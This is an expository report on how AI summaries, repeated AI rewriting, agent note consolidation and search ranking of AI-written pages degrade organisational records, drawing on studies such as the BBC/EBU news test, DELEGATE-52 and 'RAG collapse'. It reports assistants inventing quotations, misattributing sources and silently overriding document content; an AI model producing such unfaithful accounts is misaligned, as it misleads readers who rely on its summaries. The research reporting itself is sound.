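Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Most of this gap came from sourcing, where 72% of Gemini's answers had significant problems. The four assistants had significant accuracy problems at similar rates, between 18% and 22%.

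Some errors were inventions. Perplexity gave two quotations about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham that the BBC could not find in the cited articles or anywhere else. In other cases, the assistants misreported accurate sources. ChatGPT wrote that President Zelensky had described the minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States as "balanced and fair", but the cited article correctly attributed the description to his economy minister. In another answer, ChatGPT changed a politician's lack of "preparation" to a lack of "experience".

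Old sources also caused errors. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a 2006 BBC article. The claim matched its source but was nearly 20 years out of date, so someone checking the answer against the article would have missed the error unless they also looked at the date.

The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that individual broadcasters had added. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled gaps with explanation where a good reporter would have written "we don't know". This overstates certainty, because the reader gets an answer where the evidence doesn't support one.

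Error rates depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of answers about how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar. The assistants did worst on fast-changing stories, detailed information and disputed judgments. Much of what organizations need to know about their own projects is also fast-changing, detailed or disputed.

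These figures reflect searching as well as summarizing, because a bad search can lead to a bad answer. The request to use a particular broadcaster may also have made sourcing harder. And the raters worked for news organizations that want AI companies to treat their content differently, which could have made them stricter. Still, many of the errors are easy to confirm, and the similar accuracy rates suggest the problem wasn't confined to one product.

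The BBC could compare its results with those of a smaller test it ran in December 2024. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. Gemini improved most on accuracy, with its share of answers with significant accuracy problems falling from 46% to 25%. ChatGPT ran on the same model, GPT-4o, in both rounds and showed no improvement in accuracy. The comparison is rough because the BBC used paid versions of some assistants the first time and made small changes to the method.

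The EBU said in a 2025 press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No repeat seems to have appeared so far. In July 2026, when the EBU called for new rules on AI and news, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results.

A different test in 2026 had more encouraging results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes how the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Rejecting a known falsehood is a different task from reporting a true article accurately, so this test can't show whether the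 errors of 2025 have become rarer.

### Tests on newer models

Language models have improved a great deal since these studies, so the old error rates may no longer apply. But there seem to be no comparable published results on summary faithfulness for models released in the second half of 2026. It is therefore unclear whether error rates have fallen, and for which kinds of document.

Even studies published in late 2026 often used earlier models. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026) queried Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in May. It asked the models for one-sentence summaries, sometimes with an instruction to report only what the document states. The paper argues that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave well, can cause them to silently override the document.

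A summary can hinder error correction even when its facts are right. Suppose an outdated safety manual gives the wrong limit for a chemical, and a model's summary gives the correct one without comment. The reader gets the right number but doesn't learn that the manual is wrong and that other people may be following it.

*Faithful by Design* (July 2026) still found problems in summaries of clinical trials. Of six aspects of faithfulness, the summaries scored worst on unsupported claims and second worst on factual accuracy, and they often reported numerical results imprecisely or incorrectly. The scores come from one person who rated 51 outputs, so they are better evidence of which errors to look for than of how common those errors are.

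Vectara, a company that makes AI search software, has the longest-running public ranking. Since 2023, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, it has tracked how often models' summaries contain claims that the source doesn't support, using another model to detect them. The company later replaced its test articles with a set it describes as a way to push even models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to their limits. The new set contains more than 7,700 articles of between 50 and 24,000 words, according to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*.

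Harder articles test current models better, but scores from before and after the switch to them can't show a trend. The ranking also mainly measures faithfulness. It reports each model's average summary length, but a model could still score well with summaries that omit most of what a reader needs.

The only direct retest in this report of Peters and Chin-Yee's prompts on newer models is informal. Grawitch tried the prompts on the text of Peters and Chin-Yee's paper, and ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't reliably produce the same kinds of overgeneralization. This result is hopeful, but Grawitch acknowledges that one paper is far too small a sample.

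### "Artificial certainty"

Precise numbers and polished pictures can also make people more certain, even when no sentence is false. In *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous*, Leonardi and Leavell (2026) use the term "artificial certainty" for people coming to believe that an uncertain future is settled because a model has depicted it in such detail.

Their study, published in *Organization Science*, compared two regional planning organizations in the western United States, which they call Ocean and Mountain. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) reports that the study drew on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation. Both used UrbanSim, a simulation that includes machine learning. It predicts how a policy will affect housing, jobs, land prices and traffic over 20 years, down to individual plots of land. Its speculative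 scenarios look as polished as its more reliable ones, so an audience can't tell them apart by looking.

Ocean's planners emphasized the detail of the data and the sophistication of the software. They showed 3D graphics to the public and talked about what "will happen". Residents became so absorbed in the pictures that they began to treat them as the real future. They also saw less need for the planners, whose job included explaining how uncertain the future was.

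Mountain's planners also used UrbanSim but showed less of what it produced. They preferred ordinary charts to 3D graphics, used the software alongside other tools, and presented its results as subordinate to their own judgment. They also kept public discussion of what people wanted for the region separate from the modeling, and limited the public's part in the modeling. Their audiences continued to see the forecasts as abstractions and to rely on the planners to interpret them.

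The study covers only two organizations, which may have differed in other ways, and UrbanSim doesn't write summaries. But the same thing could happen with text. A report that gives one exact figure for a plot of land 20 years from now implies more precision than the evidence can support, and leaving the figure out may give readers a more accurate idea of what anyone knows.

But when experts decide how much detail other people see, as they did at Mountain, they gain the kind of influence that March and Simon described, and outsiders have less material with which to challenge them. Leonardi and Leavell studied the authority of experts, so their results don't establish that Mountain's audiences were any better at spotting a wrong forecast. Because the forecasts reach 20 years ahead, it may take that long to find out whether they were wrong.

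## What repeated AI rewriting does to a record

Most working records are rewritten more than once. Suppose the importer team has an AI assistant update its project page after each weekly meeting. The assistant reads the current page and the new minutes, then writes a new page. By week 20 it has rewritten the sentence about internal accounts 20 times, each time working from the previous version of the sentence without consulting the decision note.

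If each rewrite keeps a detail with probability $r$, the detail survives $n$ rewrites with probability $r^n$. A page that is rewritten weekly and keeps 98% of its remaining original details each time has $0.98^{20} \approx 67\%$ of them left after 20 weeks. Someone who compares each new version only with the previous one will find about 2% missing each time, and may never realize that a third of the original details are gone.

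The formula assumes that every detail is equally likely to survive a rewrite, that this chance stays the same from one rewrite to the next, and that lost details never come back. In practice, some details are more likely to survive than others. The importer's name will appear in every version of the page, while the condition about retry tests is easy to drop.

Suppose half the details on a page always survive rewriting and the other half are fragile, each with a 96% chance of surviving a rewrite. The first rewrite keeps 98% of the details overall. After 100 rewrites, 51% remain, compared with 13% if every detail had a 98% chance of surviving each rewrite. But less than 2% of the fragile details remain. If these are the conditions and exceptions, the page has lost nearly all of them.

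Compounding also depends on the assistant working from its own last version. If it wrote every page from scratch using the decision note and all the minutes, a detail it dropped in week 3 could return in week 4.

### Telephone games with people and language models

Psychologists have studied repeated retelling since Frederic Bartlett published his experiments in 1932. In his design, now called a transmission chain, one person reads a text and reproduces it, the next person reproduces that version, and so on. Bartlett's participants worked from memory, but a language model can read the previous version as it writes, so forgetting can't explain what a chain of models loses.

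In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of 50 steps, using models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. At each step, the model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers tracked the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, none of which measures factual accuracy. Chains with different starting texts could drift toward similar values, and this tendency was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended. Texts late in a chain also often differed significantly from those after the first step, so testing a single rewrite may not reveal how a text will change over many.

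In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) checked whether facts survived when models translated short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one original news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, the story was about a bus that had received a $50,000 fine over a fallen rock. After 100, it was about a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it and caused an explosion.

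The figure 50,000 survived all 100 rounds, but its currency changed, and what it described changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payment. A simple count of surviving details might still include it as a success. The figure could also make the story more convincing, because an exact sum looks as if somebody checked it.

The researchers measured the loss by splitting each text into separate claims and having another model compare them with the original. On news stories, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B lost factual accuracy roughly four times as fast through Thai as through French. Chains that randomly alternated between Llama and a Mistral model did slightly worse in French than either model alone. In Thai, they did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone.

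Lowering the temperature and using prompts that gave the model less freedom to depart from the text each reduced the distortion, but neither stopped it entirely. The effect of the stricter prompts fits Perez and colleagues' result about open-ended instructions. It does not necessarily conflict with Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that telling models to avoid inaccuracies made their summaries worse on average, because a limit on what a model may change is more specific than a general warning.

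The experiments used small, older models and translated text into Thai and back, which few companies do with their minutes. They are better evidence of how meaning shifts along a chain of rewrites than of how fast it shifts in current systems.

### Twenty edits that should change nothing

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces a stricter test, DELEGATE-52, which uses stronger models and tasks closer to office work. The benchmark covers 52 fields, from accounting to crystallography and music notation. Checking an edited document normally requires somebody to write out the correct result for comparison. DELEGATE-52 avoids this by using edits that the model could reverse.

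In one task, the model splits the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a nonprofit, into a separate file for each expense category. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges those files into one ledger in date order. Done correctly, the two steps reproduce the original ledger, so any difference in content is an error.

These two edits make one round trip. The next round trip starts from whatever ledger the first one produced and uses another reversible task, such as converting the amounts to euros and back. The test continues for 10 round trips, or 20 edits.

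Software written for each field then compares the final document with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams can lower the score sharply, but writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams makes no difference.

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. After 20 edits, the best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored 80.9%, 73.1% and 71.5%. The average loss across all 19 models was about 50%.

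Under the compounding formula, if every round trip preserved the same share as the first, the score after 10 round trips would be the first score raised to the tenth power. The table compares that prediction with the measured score for five models.

| Model | Score after 1 round trip (%) | Predicted after 10 (%) | Measured after 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
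| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 |

The formula overestimates the losses for all five. One likely reason is that fragile documents degrade early while sturdier ones hold up. Another is that most documents had fewer than 10 tasks, so later round trips often repeated edits already made to the document. But losses continued, and in a longer run of 100 edits, GPT-5.4 fell below 60%.

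A good result after the first round trip also did little to predict the result after the tenth. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were almost 16 points apart after ten.

Individual documents lost content mostly in a few large drops, which look like a gradual decline when averaged. Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical failure if it lowered the score by at least 10 points, and these failures caused about 80% of the total loss. GPT-5.4 had at least one in 55% of its runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 38%. The importer page might therefore stay almost intact for ten weeks and lose a large part of its content in the eleventh, so a clean check in week ten would give the team little assurance about the following week.

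Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the damage from the best models was mainly corruption, meaning the content was still there but wrong. Corruption can be harder to notice than deletion. An accountant can catch missing ledger entries by counting them, but counting won't reveal an entry with the wrong amount.

The damage was also greater when documents were longer or when the model was given files it didn't need. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. By default, the tests also included related files that the task didn't require, as an imperfect search of a company's folders might. Leaving these out raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

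### Python, tools and AI judges

Laban and colleagues called a model ready for a field if it still scored at least 98% after 20 edits. Python programming was the only one of the 52 fields where most models met this standard, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met it in 11 fields.

The researchers relate this to earlier findings that models do best in structured fields, where software can verify an answer during training. No comparable check exists for meeting minutes. A company that has seen AI edit its code reliably should therefore be careful about assuming AI will edit its policies equally well.

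Four GPT models did worse, by about 6 points on average, when Laban and colleagues gave them tools for reading files, writing files and running code, even though a program can change one line of a file and leave the rest alone. GPT-5.4, the best of the four, scored 68.3% with tools and 71.5% without. The models often wrote out files themselves instead of editing them with code, and they had to process two to five times as much text with tools as without.

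An organization might also ask a second AI system to check the edits. The researchers had GPT-5.4 rate how closely pairs of versions matched in meaning, and its ratings agreed only moderately with the exact scores ($\rho = 0.63$, where 1 means an identical ranking). For pairs of similar length, where the judge couldn't rely on spotting a large deletion, the correlation fell to 0.47. AI judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked much like the originals. However, the judge gave only an overall rating, and it might do better if asked to list every difference.

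### How much the test resembles real work

DELEGATE-52 is harsher than ordinary work in some ways, because it restructures a whole document repeatedly and nobody reviews the result between edits. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026) describes the benchmark as a stress test with a simplified tool set, and adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialized tools. The caveat is fair, but the note doesn't measure how much those safeguards help, and Microsoft sells such systems.

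The test is lenient in other ways. Its documents are short and its instructions are precise. In about one in six of the steps the researchers checked, the model carried out only part of the edit, which probably made the edit easier to reverse and raised the score.

The importer page also differs from the Hack Club ledger in that some loss is intended, because the assistant is supposed to shorten the minutes. DELEGATE-52 measures what models lose when they are supposed to preserve everything, so the team can't use its results to estimate how many of the details it needs will remain as the page gets shorter.

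The scores also cover only models available by early 2026, and later models may well do better. GPT-4o finished at 14.7%, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, finished at 71.5%.

Two tests from November 2026 suggest that AI systems still have difficulty editing documents faithfully, although neither test repeated its edits over many rounds. In *WordEval* (2026), many of the eight AI systems tested struggled with single operations in Word documents, and even the strongest scored lower when it had to combine several. *WordInferBench* (2026) found that an edit aimed at one object in a document could also change others.

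### Agents that rewrite their own notes

The importer page takes in new minutes every week, whereas a DELEGATE-52 document should end up as it began. AI agents that keep notes on past tasks are more like the importer page, since many revise their notes after each new task. This is a form of *consolidation*, which means rewriting many past records into a shorter text for use in their place.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such notes get better with experience. One experiment used 19 puzzles from a set based on ARC-AGI, in which the solver must work out a rule from example grids. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 without notes. The researchers then had it write notes from the correct solutions, so mistakes in the source material couldn't explain a later failure.

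When GPT-5.4 wrote its notes from all the solutions in one pass, it solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the notes. When it updated the notes after each puzzle, its success rate fell to 52.6% by the tenth round, although it could solve these puzzles without notes.

The paper's abstract misreports this result. It lists 54% as the share of puzzles that GPT-5.4 failed, but in the results section 54% is the share it still solved, and the introduction puts the failures at 46%. The August 2026 version still contains the mismatch. Anyone who files only the abstract will have roughly the right number attached to the wrong outcome, much like the £50,000 in the news story, and will need the full paper to notice.

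One-pass notes also outperformed continually updated ones in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Performance was 17 to 38 percentage points lower when the model updated its notes in batches than when it wrote them in one pass from the same records. But one-pass notes worked less well when the model pooled different kinds of chore than when it wrote separate notes for each kind.

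Zhang and colleagues also gave the agent its logs of earlier attempts instead of notes. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini completed 54% of tasks with no memory, between 58% and 85% with four versions of consolidated notes, and 90% with all the logs. But in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone and computer apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with one kind of consolidated notes, scoring 74%, compared with 70% for the best set of logs.

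### Where the damage happens

To find out which part of continual updating causes the harm, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and changed only what it could do with its notes.

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite its existing notes | 43.2 |
| Add notes while seeing the earlier ones, but not change them | 50.0 |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0 |
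| Add notes without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0 |
| Use the original records, with no notes | 76.6 |

The paper's table doesn't clearly support its claim that rewriting existing notes is the most damaging single step. Forbidding rewriting raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier notes as well raised it by another 20. The larger problem seems to be that a model reading its old notes carries their mistakes into the new ones. Deleting notes helped, presumably because it removed some of those mistakes. Even the best notes did worse than the original records, so some information was already missing after the first summary.

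Many of the bad notes had lost conditions, as the importer summary had. Without the conditions under which it applied, a lesson that worked for one kind of chore misled the agent on a similar one. In WebShop, a simulated online store, one faulty note led the agent to keep clicking to the next page when it should have bought the item. The agent's success rate rose when the researchers removed that note. They could find and remove it because they had the complete notes and could rerun the tasks, which a company usually can't do with its past decisions.

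The August version of the paper adds results for newer models. Four of them, including Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, worked as agents that could freely inspect, revise and delete their notes. All four improved at first and then declined. GLM 5.2 ended level with its score without notes, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended below its own. Claude Sonnet 5's notes were still useful at the end, when it scored 48 against 40 without them, contrary to the caption of the results table, which has every model finishing at or below its score without notes.

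The paper also reports that seven published systems for managing an agent's notes each declined from their peak in at least one setting. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any score that fluctuates randomly will also fall from its peak. The experiments that hold the source material fixed and change only the updating method are more convincing.

All of these experiments measure whether notes help an agent complete tasks. That is an imperfect test of whether a project page is true, because an accurate note may be useless and some errors may do no harm. But the comparison between updating methods probably applies to project pages too, because it tests what happens when a writer works from its own earlier text instead of the evidence.

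When the agent could choose between keeping original records and consolidating them, it mostly kept the originals, and it did better than when the researchers forced it to consolidate every time. Designs that protect original records build on this result. However, the records keep growing, and Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need something shorter. The importer team has the same choice on a smaller scale. It can let the assistant work from last week's page, or pay for it to reread the decision note and 20 sets of minutes. If the team deletes the note and the minutes, the assistant can only work from the page.

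## How AI-written documents displace their sources in search results

Keeping source records helps only if people can find them. Suppose the importer team's decision note is still in the archive, and a sales manager asks the company's AI assistant whether customers can have the new importer. The assistant finds the launch note, answers yes and cites it. The manager saves the answer as a wiki page called "Importer rollout status", and overnight the search software adds the page to its index.

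A week later, a support agent asks the same question. The search software ranks the documents in the index and passes the top ten to the language model. The wiki page, the FAQ and the launch note rank high because all three are about customer rollout. The decision note, which mentions customers in a single clause, comes twelfth, so the model never receives it. The new answer cites those three documents, and if the agent saves it too, the next answer can cite four.

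All of these citations lead back to one sentence in the launch note. Suppose documents like these are wrong one time in ten. If three writers each checked the decision independently, all three documents would be wrong only $0.1^3 = 0.1\%$ of the time. If two of the documents copy the third, all three are wrong 10% of the time, so together they are no more reliable than one. The support agent sees three citations either way. Citations multiplied similarly in the amyloid literature that Greenberg mapped, but people had to write and publish each of those reviews.

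### Why a summary can outrank its source

A search system scores each document against the query and returns the ones with the highest scores. Keyword methods, such as the widely used BM25, score a document by how often it contains the query's words, with extra weight for rare words and an adjustment for length. Neural retrievers compare embeddings. For a query $q$ and a document $d$, the score is typically

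$$s(q,d) = h_q(q) \cdot h_d(d),$$

where $h_q(q)$ and $h_d(d)$ are the two embeddings, and the dot multiplies their numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Some systems then use a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the query together with each of the best candidates and reorders them.

Relevance scores measure how well a document matches a question, not whether the document is true or whether it merely repeats another one. A page written to answer the question will often match it better than the evidence does.

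Training can also make neural retrievers favor traits that have little to do with the question. Developers train many of them on questions paired with passages people have marked as relevant, often from a large collection called MS MARCO. Training raises the scores of marked passages relative to others, so any trait common among marked passages can raise a document's score.

*Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik, 2026) found that annotators mostly mark documents as relevant when they cover a well-known topic fully and make sense on their own. Annotators often leave specialized, very technical or incomplete documents unmarked. The three neural retrievers tested had learned this bias, and documents without the favored traits were harder to find even when they were relevant. The effect was weaker and less consistent with BM25. Unlike a retry test log,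 a project page looks like the kind of document these retrievers favor, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Neural retrievers also favor documents that are short, give the relevant sentence early and repeat the name in the query. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi et al., 2025) showed this with pairs of constructed documents. One query asked who publishes the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The first document named the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of unrelated text about a town in Nigeria. The second scored higher, although it only repeated the game's name and said that it had received mixed reviews. When the researchers combined several biases in this way, the retrievers chose the document containing the answer less than 10% of the time.

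The researchers designed these documents to exploit the retrievers' weaknesses, so ordinary searches should fail much less often. But many meeting minutes also contain one relevant sentence surrounded by unrelated text.

### Whether search systems prefer AI-written text

Some neural retrievers favor AI-written text over human-written text with the same meaning. Dai, Zhou and colleagues called this "source bias" in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2023). They had language models rewrite the documents in two search collections, then mixed the rewrites with the originals. Human raters who didn't know which was which found the two versions about equally relevant.

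On a collection of scientific abstracts, BM25 ranked a relevant original first for 26.7% of queries and a relevant AI rewrite first for 21.0%. After a neural re-ranker reordered BM25's top 100 results, a relevant original came first for 19.7% of queries and a relevant AI rewrite for 39.7%.

*Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributed the bias to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. AI-written text is usually more predictable, and the paper argued that retrievers overrate predictable text.

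Two later studies point to training instead. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) tested retrievers before and after training on relevance labels. One retriever, Contriever, favored human-written text on both collections before training on MS MARCO and AI-written text on both afterward. They also measured perplexity with the retrievers' own trained components and found that it agreed with relevance only about as often as chance would predict.

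*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels leaned toward AI-written text on every dataset, although nine of the 70 differences weren't statistically significant. General-purpose embedding models gave mixed results, with one favoring human-written text on most datasets and another favoring AI-written text on most.

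Huang and colleagues still give fluency a role. Passages that people mark as relevant are more predictable than the rest, so a retriever can learn to use predictability as a shortcut for relevance, which favors AI-written passages because they are also more predictable. But the direct correlation between perplexity and retrieval score was tiny (between −0.033 and −0.021), so predictability alone explains very little of the ranking.

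A company therefore has to test its own retriever to know whether it favors AI-written text. These experiments also compare texts with the same meaning, so a reader who gets the rewrite loses little. The importer's launch note doesn't mean the same thing as the decision note, so a reader who gets it instead will be wrong.

### "Retrieval collapse"

In each of the ten rounds in *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), five language models answered sets of questions using retrieved documents, and the researchers added the answers to the index. By the end, human-written texts made up less than 10% of the top 50 results, but the models' accuracy had barely changed. Few wrong answers became right between rounds, and when the models got a question wrong, the top five results almost never contained the right answer any longer.

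The study's design explains part of this displacement. Each round added five AI-written answers per question and no new human-written text, so after ten rounds each question had about 50 AI-written answers, enough to fill the top 50 search results on their own.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), who work at the search engine company Naver, added AI-written documents more gradually in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. They took 1,000 questions with reference answers from MS MARCO and collected ten web documents for each through Google. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, write 20 documents per question, each based on a random combination of the ten originals. They told the model to act as a search-optimization specialist and include distinctive keywords from those originals.

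The researchers added one synthetic document per question in each of 20 rounds. They ranked the documents with either BM25 or GPT-5-nano, and a model then answered the question from the top ten results. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether the answer agreed with the reference. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for BM25 and the second is for GPT-5-nano.

| Synthetic documents added per question | Share of the pool (%) | Share of the top ten (%) | Share of citations (%) | Correct answers (%) |
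|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 68.2 / 68.4 |
| 5 | 33 | 43 / 45 | 56 / 53 | 69.5 / 70.2 |
| 10 | 50 | 68 / 76 | 77 / 79 | 69.1 / 70.9 |
| 20 | 67 | 81 / 80 | 87 / 82 | 67.7 / 70.2 |

In the last round, synthetic documents made up about 80% of the top ten results, while accuracy stayed within three percentage points of where it began. They would have made up about 67% if the ranking had ignored who wrote the documents.

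Accuracy held up because the synthetic documents were more likely to contain the correct answer. The judge found it in 66.8% of them, compared with 51.7% of the originals, probably because a document that combines several pages has more chances to include it. Some of their success in the ranking may therefore have been deserved.

The synthetic documents weren't independent evidence. At the start, the answering model read ten web pages, which may have had ten different authors. At the end, it typically read two of those pages and eight documents that one model had written from the same ten. If an original contained a mistake, several of the eight could repeat it, and their agreement would add almost no evidence. Someone who monitored only the accuracy of the answers would have noticed no change.

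Yu and colleagues call this the first stage of "retrieval collapse", in which AI-written documents dominate the results. In the second stage, false or low-quality documents get in. The researchers tested this second stage separately by adding deliberately misleading documents to the original ten. GPT-5-nano kept nearly all of these out of the top ten. With BM25, the misleading documents filled up to 24% of the top ten, but the answering model almost never cited them. Accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%.

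The two tests started from the same originals and used different synthetic documents, so they don't show that the first stage leads to the second. The misleading documents were also easier to reject than an honest mistake might be. The importer's FAQ is on topic, well written and mostly accurate, so it resembles the synthetic documents that rose to the top more than it resembles the misleading ones.

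### "RAG collapse"

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the model's answers never went back into the pool. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) studied what happens when they do. Both work at Graphite, which has a commercial interest in the subject because its tools track which brands and other names appear in AI answers.

In each round, a model answers a question ten times from a set of references. The researchers then have it expand one or more of the answers into an online article, which becomes a reference for later rounds. They ran three kinds of simulation:

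- *Replace All* swaps every reference for a new article in each round.
- *Replace One* swaps a single original reference in each round.
- *Search* adds one article per round to a growing pool, from which a search tool retrieves the ten most relevant passages.

Researchers ran 1,528 simulations across 1,019 questions and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 1,216 of the simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. For questions that compare named things, such as the best restaurants in a city, collapse means all ten answers in a round mention exactly the same ones. For more open questions, such as how to improve a personal brand, it means GPT-5.2 judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases of each other. About 8% of the simulations already met this definition in the first round, before the researchers added any of the model's own articles. The answers didn't collapse in a control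 without such articles.

One question was about the best streamers on Twitch, a video platform. At first, half of the answers mentioned the streamer xQc, and many mentioned another, Ninja. After five rounds, every answer mentioned xQc and none mentioned Ninja. When the researchers repeated the simulation, different names remained each time, so the outcome depended partly on chance.

A single article could be enough to make a question collapse. In the Replace One simulations with named things and GPT-5.2 Chat, the share of collapsed questions rose from 3% to 22.8% after one article replaced one reference. Replacing all the references at once raised the share only to 28.7%.

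The models cited their own articles far more often than other references. In the second round of the Replace One simulations, they cited 38.9% of their own articles, compared with 9.4% of the original references that a detector classified as AI-generated and 7.4% of those it classified as human-written. The last two rates are close, so AI authorship alone made little difference to whether the models cited a reference.

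The models' own articles also answered the questions more directly than the originals, so Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 rate the references and compared only those with full marks for directness, organization and relevance. In this group, the models cited 38.2% of their own articles and 13.3% of the originals. In a regression that accounted for eight quality ratings, a model was 26 percentage points more likely to cite an article if it had written it (95% confidence interval 23 to 29).

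The model may favor its own style. A simpler possible explanation is that it cites the article because the article states the same answer the model has just reached from nearly the same references. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations, and they didn't test whether one model favors another's articles.

Druck and Smith's references had no authorship labels, and adding them might change the result. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* told three models who had written each document and found that the models could favor documents labeled as human-written.

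Collapse in this sense is also different from error. The researchers left out factual questions because a question with one correct answer should get the same answer every time. Everyone who asks about the importer should be told that customers can't have it yet, and perfect agreement on such a question is harmful only if the shared answer is wrong.

### Evidence from real document stores

Neither experiment followed a false claim through a company's records. The synthetic documents in Yu and colleagues' main test were more often correct than their sources, and Druck and Smith's questions had no single right answer. Both experiments used public web pages and fixed in advance how many AI-written documents to add. A company's document collection may have restricted folders, official versions of some pages and employees who correct the wiki. It may also have only one record of a decision, whereas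 many web pages answer a popular question.

A third simulation did start with false records. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) let an agent answer questions from a store of records and add its conclusions to the store without deleting anything. In one set of 220 runs, 90% of the records were false at the start. By the end, false records were the majority in 173 stores, a clear minority in 39, and in between in 8. The outcome depended mainly on how readily the model copied the false records it retrieved.

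An average would describe almost none of these stores, and it could also misdescribe a company where some topics stay accurate and others fill up with errors. But the agent drew its records at random, and when the researchers ranked them by embeddings instead, the share of runs that ended mostly false changed by 50 percentage points. They don't claim their results show how often this happens in deployed systems.

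Nobody seems to have published measurements of how often saved AI answers outrank their sources in a company's own search. Vendor warnings, such as WWT's *Garbage In, Garbage Amplified*, rely on hypothetical teams. The closest field data comes from the public web, where Druck and Smith collected the references ChatGPT cited when answering their questions and ran them through the AI-text detector GPTZero. It classified 38.9% as wholly or partly AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Detectors make mistakes, and the figures don't show how many of these pages repeat an AI system's earlier answers.

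*Will Microsoft 365 Copilot Errors and Hallucinations Eventually Corrupt the Microsoft Graph?* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2024) describes asking Copilot what happens to items that an administrator "soft-deletes". Copilot named the wrong folder and cited four sources, none of which contained the mistake. The writer saved the answer as a page, corrected the error there, and asked again in different words. Copilot repeated the error and also cited the corrected page.

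This single case shows that a saved answer can become a source for the next one. Correcting the saved page may not be enough, because the error here probably came from the model itself. A colleague who saw the new citation would have had to open the page to find that it contradicted the answer.

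## What happens when models learn from model-written text

A saved AI answer can mislead people who find it through search without changing the model that wrote it. If a company also trains a model on such answers, their gaps and errors become part of the model.

Suppose the company behind the importer fine-tunes its support model every quarter, that is, trains an existing model further on a particular set of texts. The company trains the first version on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs written by support staff, one of which is about very large files that fail to import. That version then writes 1,000 new pairs, which the company uses to train the next version, and so on.

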